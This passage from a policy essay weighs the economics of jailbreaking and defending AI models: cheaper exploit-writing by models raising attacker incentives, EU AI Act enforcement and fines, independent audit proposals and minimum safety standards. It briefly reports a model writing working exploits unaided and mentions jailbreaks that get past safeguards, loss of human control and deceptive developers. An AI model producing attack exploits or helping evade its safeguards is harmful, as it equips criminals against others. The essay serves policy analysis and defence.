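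A jailbreak is also worth more than it used to be. The *AI Safety Index* cites research in which Anthropic's Mythos system wrote working exploits without human guidance, sometimes for under $50 per run. A criminal who gets past a model's safeguards no longer needs weeks of skilled work to turn its answers into an attack. So someone who would once have given up after spending $500 on a jailbreak may now be willing to spend $50,000.

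Developers can use the same cheap labour to attack their own models before release, without paying retail prices for it. They can also spend money on obstacles that cheaper computing doesn't help attackers overcome. An attacker with a fast machine can run a million attempts overnight, but not if every hundredth attempt loses them an account that they need a verified identity to replace.

### Rules meant to raise investment

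A law can make developers pay to reduce risks that would otherwise fall on others. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce serious risks to society. A voluntary Code of Practice adds some detail and names four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of human control. Emmerson and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify which technical tests count as evidence that a developer has done enough.

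These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its AI Office gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with Anthropic's recent revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion a year. Such a company would have reason to spend up to $100 million to avoid the fine if it saw a 5% chance of one, but only up to $2 million if it saw a 0.1% chance.

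The chance depends on whether the office can detect weak safeguards. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. UK AISI's experience suggests that skilled testers can find serious weaknesses in a few hours or days, so a small team could still do useful work, but it would struggle to follow every new version of every leading model.

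The office also has new channels for complaints from the public, from businesses that build on a model, and from whistleblowers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. The article also says that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

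Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed the Act's rules for certain high-risk uses until December 2027, and its rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). These delays do not affect the duties on general-purpose models, which the AI Office has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026.

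Independent audits would make such duties easier to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify developers' claims using confidential information, as accountants do with a company's books. Deliberate misuse is one of four kinds of risk the audits would cover. Auditors could also inspect how a company divides its computing power, which would have settled the argument about OpenAI's 20%.

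The proposal has four levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues recommend that all leading developers meet the lowest, which matches the best current practice. They want the most advanced companies to move soon to the second, where auditors rely less on what the company tells them. The top two levels, at which auditors could increasingly rule out deception, are not yet feasible. Several of the authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would gain business from such a scheme. But they also propose a body to police the auditors, and want the field to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

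By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had committed to third-party audits, but the Future of Life Institute found that developers' safety frameworks still sometimes lacked genuinely independent ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require companies that want public contracts to undergo audits and carry explicit insurance for AI risks. An insurer that has to pay for an attack has a reason to check which filters the company is running.

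A shared minimum standard, such as the one FAR.AI proposes, addresses the fear of losing ground more directly, because competitors have to bear the same cost. In Tsoy's model, a minimum level of safety raises investment whether the rule applies to the developer or to the businesses that use its model. An earlier model by Laufer and colleagues suggested that weak regulation could lower safety. Tsoy does not find this effect and attributes it to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of competition and bargaining.

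Tsoy finds that strict rules reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive a developer out of the market. The largest companies should be able to afford a standard that requires only defences already used in public products. Small developers would find it harder to afford, unless larger ones share their classifiers or sell them cheaply.
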